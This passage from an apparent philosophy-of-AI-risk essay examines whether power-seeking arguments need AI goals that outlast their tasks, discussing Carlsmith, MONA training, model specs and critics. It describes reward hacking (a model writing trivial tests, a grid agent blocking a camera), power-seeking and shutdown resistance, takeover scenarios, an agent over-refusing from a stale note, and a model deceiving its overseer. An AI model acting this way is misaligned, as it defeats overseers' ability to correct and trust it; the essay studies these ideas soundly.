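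In both runs, an agent could contribute by proving one statement, without having a goal that covered the whole project. This supports Drexler's view that large projects can consist of many limited tasks. But dividing the proof of Fermat's theorem took real work, because its parts depend on each other and a person or agent had to work out how. The proof therefore differs from a thousand separate one-hour problems, which METR doesn't count as a thousand-hour task because anyone could hand them out to a thousand people.

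### Why a long task is still not a lasting goal

According to Anthropic's record of the first run, the agents started in the early hours of 7 August, and the platform marked the theorem as proved on 17 August. An agent whose only objective was to formalize this theorem would have had no use for more computers on 18 August, and no reason to object to being switched off.

Suppose the agent had instead wanted as much mathematics as possible to be formalized. On 18 August, it would have wanted to keep the computers and start another theorem. Until then, the two agents could have behaved identically, since both needed the computers and benefited from finishing. An observer who watched only the project couldn't have told which goal the agent had.

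A longer task therefore makes the two readings more alike, because during a ten-year assignment a system can have as much time to benefit from power as it would with a lasting goal. The readings still differ in what they imply for the end of the assignment.

However, long tasks could lead to lasting goals. Training on them might produce aims that persist after a task ends, an agent might carry an aim into later sessions through its notes, or people might give it instructions that never expire.

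### Aims left over from training

Carlsmith expects training on tasks with many steps to produce longer horizons by default. Direct evidence is scarce, but he gives an example of how training can leave an aim that outlasts its usefulness. The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of simple creatures in a world where trees offered shelter from predators. Carlsmith recounts that the creatures became so attached to trees that those too old to reproduce would starve rather than leave them. The attachment had helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and selection did not remove it later in life.

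This shows that an aim can persist after it stops serving its original purpose, but not that training on long tasks produces goals about the distant future, since a creature that stays near a tree may care only about the present.

Long tasks could even favour short-term aims. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to take many correct steps to find keys and leave a level, so a program that earns reward only for leaving learns very slowly. It learns faster if it also earns reward for seeing things it couldn't predict. Carlsmith uses this example to argue that aims with quick feedback have an advantage when the real objective gives slow feedback. A system trained this way might keep looking for the next surprise in every later task, but it wouldn't be planning years ahead.

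Slow feedback also limits how long training tasks can be. Developers can't repeat a task thousands of times if they have to wait five years each time to find out whether the system made a company grow. If they train it on shorter tasks, a five-year aim has to come from generalization, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect, or from the instructions.

Liu et al. and Alparslan et al. both studied the effects of training, but neither varied the length of the training tasks, so their experiments don't settle whether longer tasks turn task objectives into lasting goals. Researchers could test this more directly by training one copy of a model on one-hour tasks and another on week-long tasks with similar content. They could then give both copies the same short assignment and see whether the copy trained on week-long tasks more often sacrificed the result for a benefit that came after the deadline.

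### Memory and handover notes

A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, so one session can affect the next only through something outside the network. Agents that work for days therefore write notes, save files and update task lists. Early attempts in the Fermat project failed when agents lost track of the project's state.

Notes can also cause an agent to pursue an aim for longer than anyone intended. Suppose a manager tells an agent to avoid new spending until the end of June, and the agent writes "keep spending down" in its notes. In September, an agent in another session reads the note and refuses to replace a broken server. It refuses because the note left out the end date, not because it has a lasting desire to save money.

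A record can also carry behaviour from one model to another. In Menon and colleagues' simulated fund, some models continued the drift of the model they replaced, although they were still working on the same task.

People can inspect and correct notes much more easily than weights. They can put an expiry date on each instruction, record who approved it, and start a new session without the old notes to see whether the behaviour disappears. This becomes harder if the agent writes too much for anyone to read, or if developers let models keep learning while they work. Carlsmith expects demand for systems that learn on the job, and thinks developers could struggle to predict what abilities such systems will gain. Developers might also struggle to predict the systems' aims, because an aim that began in one assignment could end up in the weights.

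### Instructions with no natural end

The task "grow this company" has no finishing point, unlike "prove this theorem". An agent told to grow a company could always make it larger, and plans that took twenty years to produce growth could still serve that objective.

People already give agents fairly open-ended instructions. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes an experiment in which a short program restarted Claude each time a session finished. Claude's instructions were to break a problem into pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The loop had no stopping point, so Claude had no choice about continuing, although in one case it shut the loop down by accident.

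This is good evidence that people will set up agents to run with no planned end. It is very weak evidence that the agents have lasting goals, because the loop kept the work going by giving each session the prompt again. A model with no goal beyond the current session could have behaved the same way.

Whether a long task gives an agent a lasting goal depends largely on how the agent interprets its standing instructions. An agent told to grow a company might adopt a conditional objective, to help the company grow for as long as the manager wants this, or a goal of making the company as large as possible. A conditional objective can still guide long-term plans. For example, the agent might sign a five-year lease because the company will need the building, and still hand over its work when someone else takes its job.

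The evidence is mixed on which interpretation AI models adopt. When Menon and colleagues changed the fund's goal partway through, some models switched immediately, as they would if their objective were conditional, and others didn't. None of these models had a chance to prevent the change, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have tried.

A manager can also replace a standing instruction with a series of bounded ones. For example, the agent could help the company grow until the end of the quarter, then report its results and stop unless somebody renewed the assignment. It would still need to know which investments were worthwhile over several years, but the manager could include that information in its instructions. The risk is that busy managers would renew every assignment without reading the report.

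### What would persist

A goal that outlasts a task has to be stored somewhere, and where it is stored affects how dangerous it is and how people could remove it.

| Where the aim is | How it lasts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | The copy keeps working from the same text | Closing the session |
| Notes, databases and scripts | Each new copy reads or runs them | Correcting or deleting them |
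| The model's weights | Every copy uses the same weights | Retraining or withdrawing the model |
| A trained character | Developers train each new model towards the same description | Changing the description and training a new model |

A single running copy is poorly suited to holding a long-term aim, at least in current systems. The Fermat agents needed shared records to stay organized for 11 days, and a copy with a ten-year aim would need a way to keep it through many restarts. The copy could write the aim in a file, but the aim would then depend on later copies reading the file and acting on it.

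Shared records can keep a project going even when the model changes. The first Fermat run used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The second run used an early version of Fable 5.2 and received 47 results from the first. The project continued because people wanted it to, and there is no reason to think either model would have gone back to the theorem by itself if those people had deleted the list of statements.

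An aim in the weights fits the demanding reading much better because every copy would have it, whatever the task, and deleting a prompt or a file wouldn't affect it. But it would help copies on unrelated tasks cooperate only if it concerned a shared outcome, such as a particular company dominating its industry, rather than each copy's own assignment.

A model's character could outlast its weights. Developers who want customers to recognize a model's personality and values may train its successor to have the same ones. The model then doesn't need to protect its character, because the company preserves it. The preserved values include a lasting goal about outcomes only if some of them concern the state of the world, as a wish to end poverty does, rather than the model's own conduct, as honesty mostly does.

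### Two views of what a model should want

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and the two companies take different approaches to lasting values.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions or from the document itself. It specifically rules out added goals such as self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and accumulating computing power or credentials. For longer work, the assistant should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must ask for approval. Each scope also needs a time or condition at which the assistant stops unless somebody renews the scope, so an open-ended task such as "grow this company" would become a bounded assignment.

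In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to have good values of its own that stay stable across tasks and under pressure from users. These include honesty, care for the people Claude deals with, and concern for the wider world. On the demanding reading, then, Anthropic is trying to create some lasting preferences, and a few of them are about outcomes.

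Anthropic considered training an AI system to care only about following instructions from an outside source. It accepts that such a system would be less likely to resist human control for the sake of its own values. Its main worry is that if the system stopped caring about obedience in some situation, it would have no other values to restrain it. Anthropic also fears that training for obedience and indifference could have bad effects in other situations.

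The constitution combines stable values with a very high priority on not undermining human oversight. Claude should not resist correction or shutdown, even if it disagrees, and should not seek power without authorization. If Claude's values turn out to be flawed, people can still correct them, and if its commitment to oversight fails, good values might prevent the worst results. When Claude works unattended, it may, under the constitution, bring a process to an orderly close if it notices that nobody knows the process is still running. It should also write notes to itself clearly enough that people can check who approved what.

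The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because an assistant that reliably follows OpenAI's rules also has a lasting disposition to respect the limits of every new task. OpenAI tries to avoid an assistant with its own projects. Anthropic accepts more risk of that so that its model might behave decently when its instructions fail. Both documents describe intentions, and neither shows that training has achieved them.

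### Training for short horizons

A developer could also try to prevent long-range aims by changing what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action if it leads to more reward later. With r for the reward at each step and γ for the discount factor, the training favours actions at step t that increase

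rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

This lets a system learn to set up a reward several steps in advance, including by methods that its trainers would reject if they understood them. In MONA, the training signal for an action is only

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is an overseer's rating of how useful the action seems for the future. The overseer gives this rating without waiting to see what happens. The system can still take actions with long-term benefits, but it learns to take them because the overseer expects the benefits, and later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions.

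Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward when the program passes. The program passes 60% of the time with thorough tests and 95% of the time with trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests before the model writes the program and rates the thorough ones 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.3. The program's later success does not affect how the model learns to write tests, so the model learns to write thorough ones.

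Farquhar and colleagues tried a task of this kind with language models. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy, and MONA prevented this. In a simpler experiment, an agent in a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the game. An agent trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in more. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, because blocking the camera would have earned it only rewards that its training ignored.

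MONA's main drawback is that the system can learn only the long-term strategies that the overseer recognizes as promising. If a strange intermediate theorem were the key to a proof, ordinary reinforcement learning could reward the step that produced it. Under MONA, an overseer who saw no use for the theorem would give that step a low rating, which would discourage it. An overseer with better foresight reduces this loss of performance, but rating every step of a long project accurately could require a lot of expert time or another capable AI system.

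A model trained with MONA could also still deceive the overseer within a single step, for instance by writing a report that looks better than it is. And because MONA determines only what training rewards, a model that had already picked up a long-term goal from human writing might keep it if the goal never led to an action that the overseer rated badly.

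## Whether either side shifts between the two readings

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses and seems valid only because nobody notices the change. Suppose someone argues that the committee needs a chair and there is a chair in the corridor, so the corridor has what the committee needs. Both premises can be true only if "chair" means a person in the first and a piece of furniture in the second.

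Someone might suspect the argument for AI risk of doing the same with "objectives":

1. Companies have strong reasons to build AI systems that pursue objectives.
2. Systems that pursue objectives have strong reasons to seek power on a large scale.
3. So companies have strong reasons to build systems that have strong reasons to seek power on a large scale.

The first claim is easy to accept if a driver's destination counts as an objective, while the second is easier to accept if an objective is more like a hope about the next hundred years. We can test whether the argument depends on shifting between these meanings by keeping one meaning throughout and checking whether the support for each premise is still enough for the next.

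### The six premises under one meaning

The table does this for Carlsmith's six premises, starting from the minimal reading.

| Premise | Reading that its support establishes | Reading that the next step needs |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | Minimal | Minimal |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Minimal, with a long horizon for some jobs | Minimal, since even a brief objective can have flaws |
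| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | Minimal, since training can produce flawed objectives of any length | A horizon long enough to gain power and use it, in situations that really arise |
| Unintended power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | The same long enough horizon, if the third premise has established it | Either reading, if the harm is irreversible; otherwise something has to keep people from recovering |
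| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | Either reading, depending on how it happens | Neither, since only the result matters |
| That is an existential catastrophe | Neither, since it concerns the value of humanity's future | No further step |

Carlsmith supports the first premise mainly with forecasts. One model, based on estimates of the human brain's computing power, gave more than a 65% chance of "transformative" AI by 2070. Forecasts like this concern what AI systems will be able to do, so they are equally good evidence whether the systems' objectives last an hour or a century.

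For the second premise, Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect APS systems: they would be useful, training them might be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, and planning might develop by accident in sophisticated systems. He counts all three as incentives. In his sense, if people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. By the same logic, if the cheapest way to train a good planner happened to produce lasting goals, there could be incentives to build systems with those goals even though no customer asked for them.

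But Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, which doesn't support lasting goals in this way. Planning helps when there is little room for trial and error, and with parts of a job such as gathering information or managing a budget. A planner that drops each objective at the end of the day can still be useful in all these ways. Companies also want to automate some projects that take years, which supports long horizons for those projects but not goals that outlast them.

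The suspicion is partly right. The general usefulness of planning supports only the minimal reading, while large-scale power-seeking usually requires a long horizon. Whether the argument can get from the first to the second depends on the third premise.

### From possible situations to real ones

Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if problems with its objectives would never cause unintended behaviour in any physically possible situation. If a system falls short of this because it plans for a flawed objective, his instrumental convergence hypothesis predicts only that it would seek power in some possible situation.

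That condition is easy to meet. A system whose objectives last ten minutes could meet it because of a possible situation in which one command would let it take over a thousand computers, even though that situation might never arise. The third premise is harder to satisfy, because it concerns situations that a system would encounter in use. Carlsmith notes in his discussion of myopia that short-term objectives seem to encourage power-seeking in fewer possible situations than long-term ones do. So the shorter a system's horizon, the less we can infer about real situations from the fact that it would seek power in some possible one.

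Suppose a company gives a planner a million assignments. One in 10,000 lasts for years and has a flaw in its objective that makes taking control of other computers worthwhile. The planner will have a reason to take control of them in 100 assignments, even if it forgets each assignment once it is finished. If every assignment lasted an hour and taking control of the computers took a day, the planner would never have that reason.

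The third premise therefore requires only some objectives with long enough horizons, or situations in which a system can gain and use power very quickly. It doesn't require the demanding reading, since one dangerous assignment among many safe ones can be enough.

Lasting goals could matter more for the fifth premise, which requires disempowerment to be permanent. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it. A system whose objective has lapsed is more like the contamination, because it may leave terrible damage but has no further reason to stop anyone from repairing it. The damage could still be permanent if nobody survived to repair it, or if other systems with unfinished tasks kept control.

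### Carlsmith's warning and his later criticism

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith described the step from planning to power-seeking as one of the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead. The step relies on the prediction that a system will seek power if it would plan for a flawed objective in some situation, power would promote that objective there, and the system's model of the world is good enough to show this. He warned that the prediction might fail for weak versions of "planning" and "awareness", and that people could confuse weaker and stronger concepts at different points in their reasoning.

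How long an objective lasts matters to the second condition, because power doesn't promote an objective that will lapse before the system can use that power. The prediction can therefore be correct on the minimal reading, but it leaves open how often a planner will have enough time to use power.

Carlsmith can hold that power is useful almost by definition and still call his hypothesis an empirical claim. If "power" means whatever helps with many objectives, it follows that power helps with many objectives. But whether a particular system can get control of a data centre before its deadline, and whether it would consider doing so, are empirical questions.

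Carlsmith also considers dropping the word "objectives" altogether. On that version of the argument, we observe that a system brings about a certain kind of result in many complicated circumstances. If we expect it to do the same in a new situation where power would help, we should expect it to seek power. He admits that the case is weaker if developers trained the system to get results without any visible power-seeking.

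This version doesn't avoid the problem of duration. If a system has reliably produced working software by the end of each session, that is good evidence that it will do so in an unfamiliar programming language, but much weaker evidence that it will act now for the sake of software somebody might need in ten years. An advocate would still have to say which kind of result the system reliably produces.

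In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith says his earlier report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the comparison between a system's best option for seeking power and its best alternative. He wasn't admitting to an equivocation about duration, because this criticism would apply even if every AI system had goals that lasted forever. He covers duration separately by making an adequate time horizon one of his conditions.

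### The repaired premise

Carlsmith doesn't commit a fallacy here. He defines APS systems without requiring long-term objectives and uses that definition throughout, so the meaning of the term doesn't change between premises. He also discusses short-term objectives openly. What the 2021 report has is a gap in the support for instrumental convergence, because the main case for it doesn't say how far ahead an objective must reach. The 2025 conditions fill that gap with a premise that needs evidence. It could read:

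> Some deployed APS systems will encounter situations where they pursue a flawed objective that counts results far enough into the future for them to gain power and use it. In those situations, their best power-seeking plan will also score higher, all things considered, than their best alternative.

This premise doesn't require an objective to outlast its task. "Far enough ahead" has no fixed length, since a faster system needs less time. Besides showing that deployed systems can plan, the evidence would have to show what horizons they have, how quickly they could gain power, and how they weigh that power against everything else that affects their choices.

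Adding the condition about horizons may not justify lowering Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, because his 40% for the third premise probably makes some allowance for short horizons already. His discussion of myopia is part of his case for that premise. If the 40% ignored horizons, a reader who thinks there is only a 50% chance that deployed systems will look far enough ahead should halve the total, from about 5% to about 2.5%, but if the 40% already allows for them, halving the total would count the same doubt twice.

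### What happens when people restate the argument

An argument that is consistent in the original can become inconsistent when someone combines it with a summary. Hadshar's review lists the pursuit of goals over long periods among the preconditions for the risk. It finds a fairly strong theoretical case that "sufficiently capable and goal-directed" systems would seek power, but weak empirical evidence. One explanation it offers is that current systems may not be goal-directed enough.

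That argument is also consistent, because it starts from the stronger requirement, but it needs different evidence. A program like MuZero shows that the kind of planning Carlsmith describes is possible, but not that a system will pursue goals consistently over long periods. Someone who used MuZero to support Hadshar's precondition would be making the shift that critics suspect.

Critics can also quote the wrong passage as a writer's definition. One critic of AI takeover scenarios added an appendix on how various writers define the systems they worry about. For Carlsmith, it quoted a passage about how easily a system could obtain computing power. Carlsmith commented that this was not his definition and gave the three properties of an APS system instead.

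The mistake did little to weaken the critic's case, which was mainly that scientific research, weapons development and the manipulation of large groups would take longer than such scenarios assume. The critic had also said that the exact definitions weren't vital. But the argument about pace does affect the repaired premise. If the critic is right and even a very capable system would need years to gain enough power, its objectives would have to extend years ahead, and an objective that lasted a week would be too short.

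In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that "wanting", in a weak sense, tends to come with the ability to do long tasks, because such tasks require a system to steer a complicated world into a particular state. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to describe it as having a goal.

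That is a reason to expect a system to keep a target throughout a long task, but not to expect the target to last beyond it. The blender's behaviour would be just as impressive if it stopped pursuing apples once it had blended them. A reader who went from "this system can finish a year-long project" to "this system wants things" and then to "this system will still want them next year" would be adding something the definition doesn't include.

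### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad's paper on instrumental convergence identifies a different weakness, in the move between three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as money or power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

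Suppose an AI system raises money for a hospital over ten years. More influence over wealthy donors would help it, so the first claim holds. If it then works to gain that influence, the second holds as well. The third claim is much stronger, because it holds only if the system is willing to take control of humanity to pay for the hospital.

The system's time horizon mainly affects the first claim. If the fundraising campaign ended in an hour, influence that took a month to build would be useless. But extending the campaign to a hundred years wouldn't establish the third claim, because the system might still refuse to threaten or deceive anyone. A system with no such scruples might try to take control even for a one-hour objective, if it could do so in a few minutes. Whether a system's goals last a long time is therefore a separate question from whether Thorstad is right.

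Thorstad also points out that "misaligned" has a weak and a strong sense. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody should expect it to take over the world. The argument works only if the system's values are wrong in a more serious way, such as "catastrophic underweighting", in which a system gives far too little importance to some kinds of human disempowerment. Evidence that training often produces small errors doesn't show that it produces errors this serious.

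This is closer to a real equivocation than anything about the length of objectives, because it is easy to predict that systems will be misaligned in the weak sense, but the danger comes from misalignment in the strong sense. Carlsmith again avoids the fallacy, since his electrical grid system is misaligned without seeking power and he offers a separate hypothesis to connect misalignment with power-seeking. But he still needs evidence for that connection.

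Thorstad sees another change of subject when Turner and colleagues move from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at the expense of others. He replies that avoiding shutdown is more relevant to a later stage of the argument. If an agent already wants to disempower humanity, its tendency to avoid shutdown makes it harder to stop, but that doesn't show why it would want to disempower anyone. In the theorems, power also means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent could seek in order to save the whales.

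### A similar dispute about intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that a different version of the argument equivocates over "intelligence". Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

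According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of achieving a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but that one of them becomes false if both use the same sense. If both are about general intelligence, the second is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a far more intelligent system should be able to as well. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than people, but it isn't clear how a program that models only the board would begin to model anything else.

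Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. For example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Since changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, it would usually keep the goal. An exception would be if a more powerful system threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and promised to maintain 10¹⁷ of them if it did. Häggström leaves open whether the existence of objective moral truths would make a difference.

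In both disputes, evidence for a broader category doesn't establish a narrower one, since general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence and a lasting goal is one kind of objective. But Müller and Cannon argue that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true. Keeping one meaning of "objective" doesn't make any of Carlsmith's premises false, although it makes the third harder to support. Carlsmith can also directly answer the point about board games, because his definition includes strategic awareness.

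Häggström's reply, however, depends on the goal lasting beyond the decision to keep or change it. The paperclip system has a reason to keep its goal because paperclips made after that decision count toward it. A goal with a midnight deadline would give the system no such reason after midnight.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't recognize that protecting ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. This is a reasonable way to define a final goal, but under it no such switch could count as a change of final goal. We therefore can't use the definition to determine whether a real system will defend the task it is working on. An agent that stops filing invoices as soon as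 its manager cancels the job may have had a conditional objective from the start.

### Whether critics make the opposite shift

Critics can also shift between the two readings. Suppose someone argues that current models have no reason to resist shutdown or acquire resources because they have no lasting goals. Models without lasting goals have no objectives in the demanding sense, but the conclusion follows only if they also have none in the minimal sense, or if their tasks never make power worth seeking. For example, the agent described earlier, with a 10% chance of finishing its only task, had a reason to take extra computing power even at an 85% risk of shutdown.

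A model with no lasting goals has no reason of its own to resist once its task is over, but this doesn't apply while the task is still running, which could be for hours or years.

Some critics' titles invite the broader conclusion, including *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) and *Computers Don't Want*. Drexler warns that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved. A chess program may not want anything the way a hungry person wants food, but it will still defend its queen. *Computers Don't Want* acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't rely on AI systems having desires of their own, so pointing out that machines lack feelings wouldn't be enough to defeat it.

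Drexler comes closer to making the shift in *The Resource Frame*, where he treats final goals as long-term by definition. By that definition, a task-bound system has no final goals, but that doesn't exempt it from instrumental convergence, because the reasoning behind the thesis works for any goal that power could help achieve in time. His argument about training for efficiency doesn't depend on the definition, but it supports a more limited conclusion, since gathering resources isn't wasteful when a task is hard enough to need them.

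The blog Bayesian Investor summarizes another of Drexler's claims carefully: systems made from components with narrow goals "don't need to develop much broader goals". This means developers can avoid broader goals, but it doesn't imply that they will, or that a narrow goal can never make power useful. Carlsmith objects that many of Drexler's arguments about usefulness concern self-improving or "unbounded" agents, which his own argument doesn't require. Even if companies don't need unbounded agents, they might still want agents that can manage a project for five years.

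The same confusion came up in the comments on Soares's post about wanting. One commenter suggested a clearer wording for people who say that language models don't want things in the relevant sense: models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, or preferences about the training objective, unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to give them some. The commenter agreed with that claim and saw no conflict with their own views about AI. Both sides could accept it and still disagree about what a model would do with a goal given in a prompt.

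Elsewhere in the comments, one person said they could think of plans to destroy the world without wanting to carry them out. Another objected that this changed the topic, which was whether a system could do something difficult without wanting anything at all. The example showed only that someone can make a plan without wanting its result, and that person might still want something else, such as to win the argument.

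Other critics' objections don't depend on how long goals last. Garfinkel's couch potato could have the same quiet preferences for decades. Thorstad's objections concern how much a system values power relative to other things. Grace describes large, powerful, clearly goal-directed systems that already exist and have goals that don't match humanity's, a description that fits corporations. Grace accepts that these systems seek power, but argues that people have kept the resulting problems under some kind of control. A defender of the argument would have to show why AI systems would be harder to control than corporations. Proving that AI systems' goals last longer wouldn't be enough, since some corporations have pursued profit for centuries.

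A critic who wants to rely on the absence of lasting goals can repair the inference by adding the condition that none of the system's tasks is long or hard enough to make seeking power worthwhile. If that is true, and the system's objectives all end with its tasks, then the system has no instrumental reason to seek power. The added condition is plausible for a program that translates a sentence, but much less plausible for an agent with five years to grow a company.
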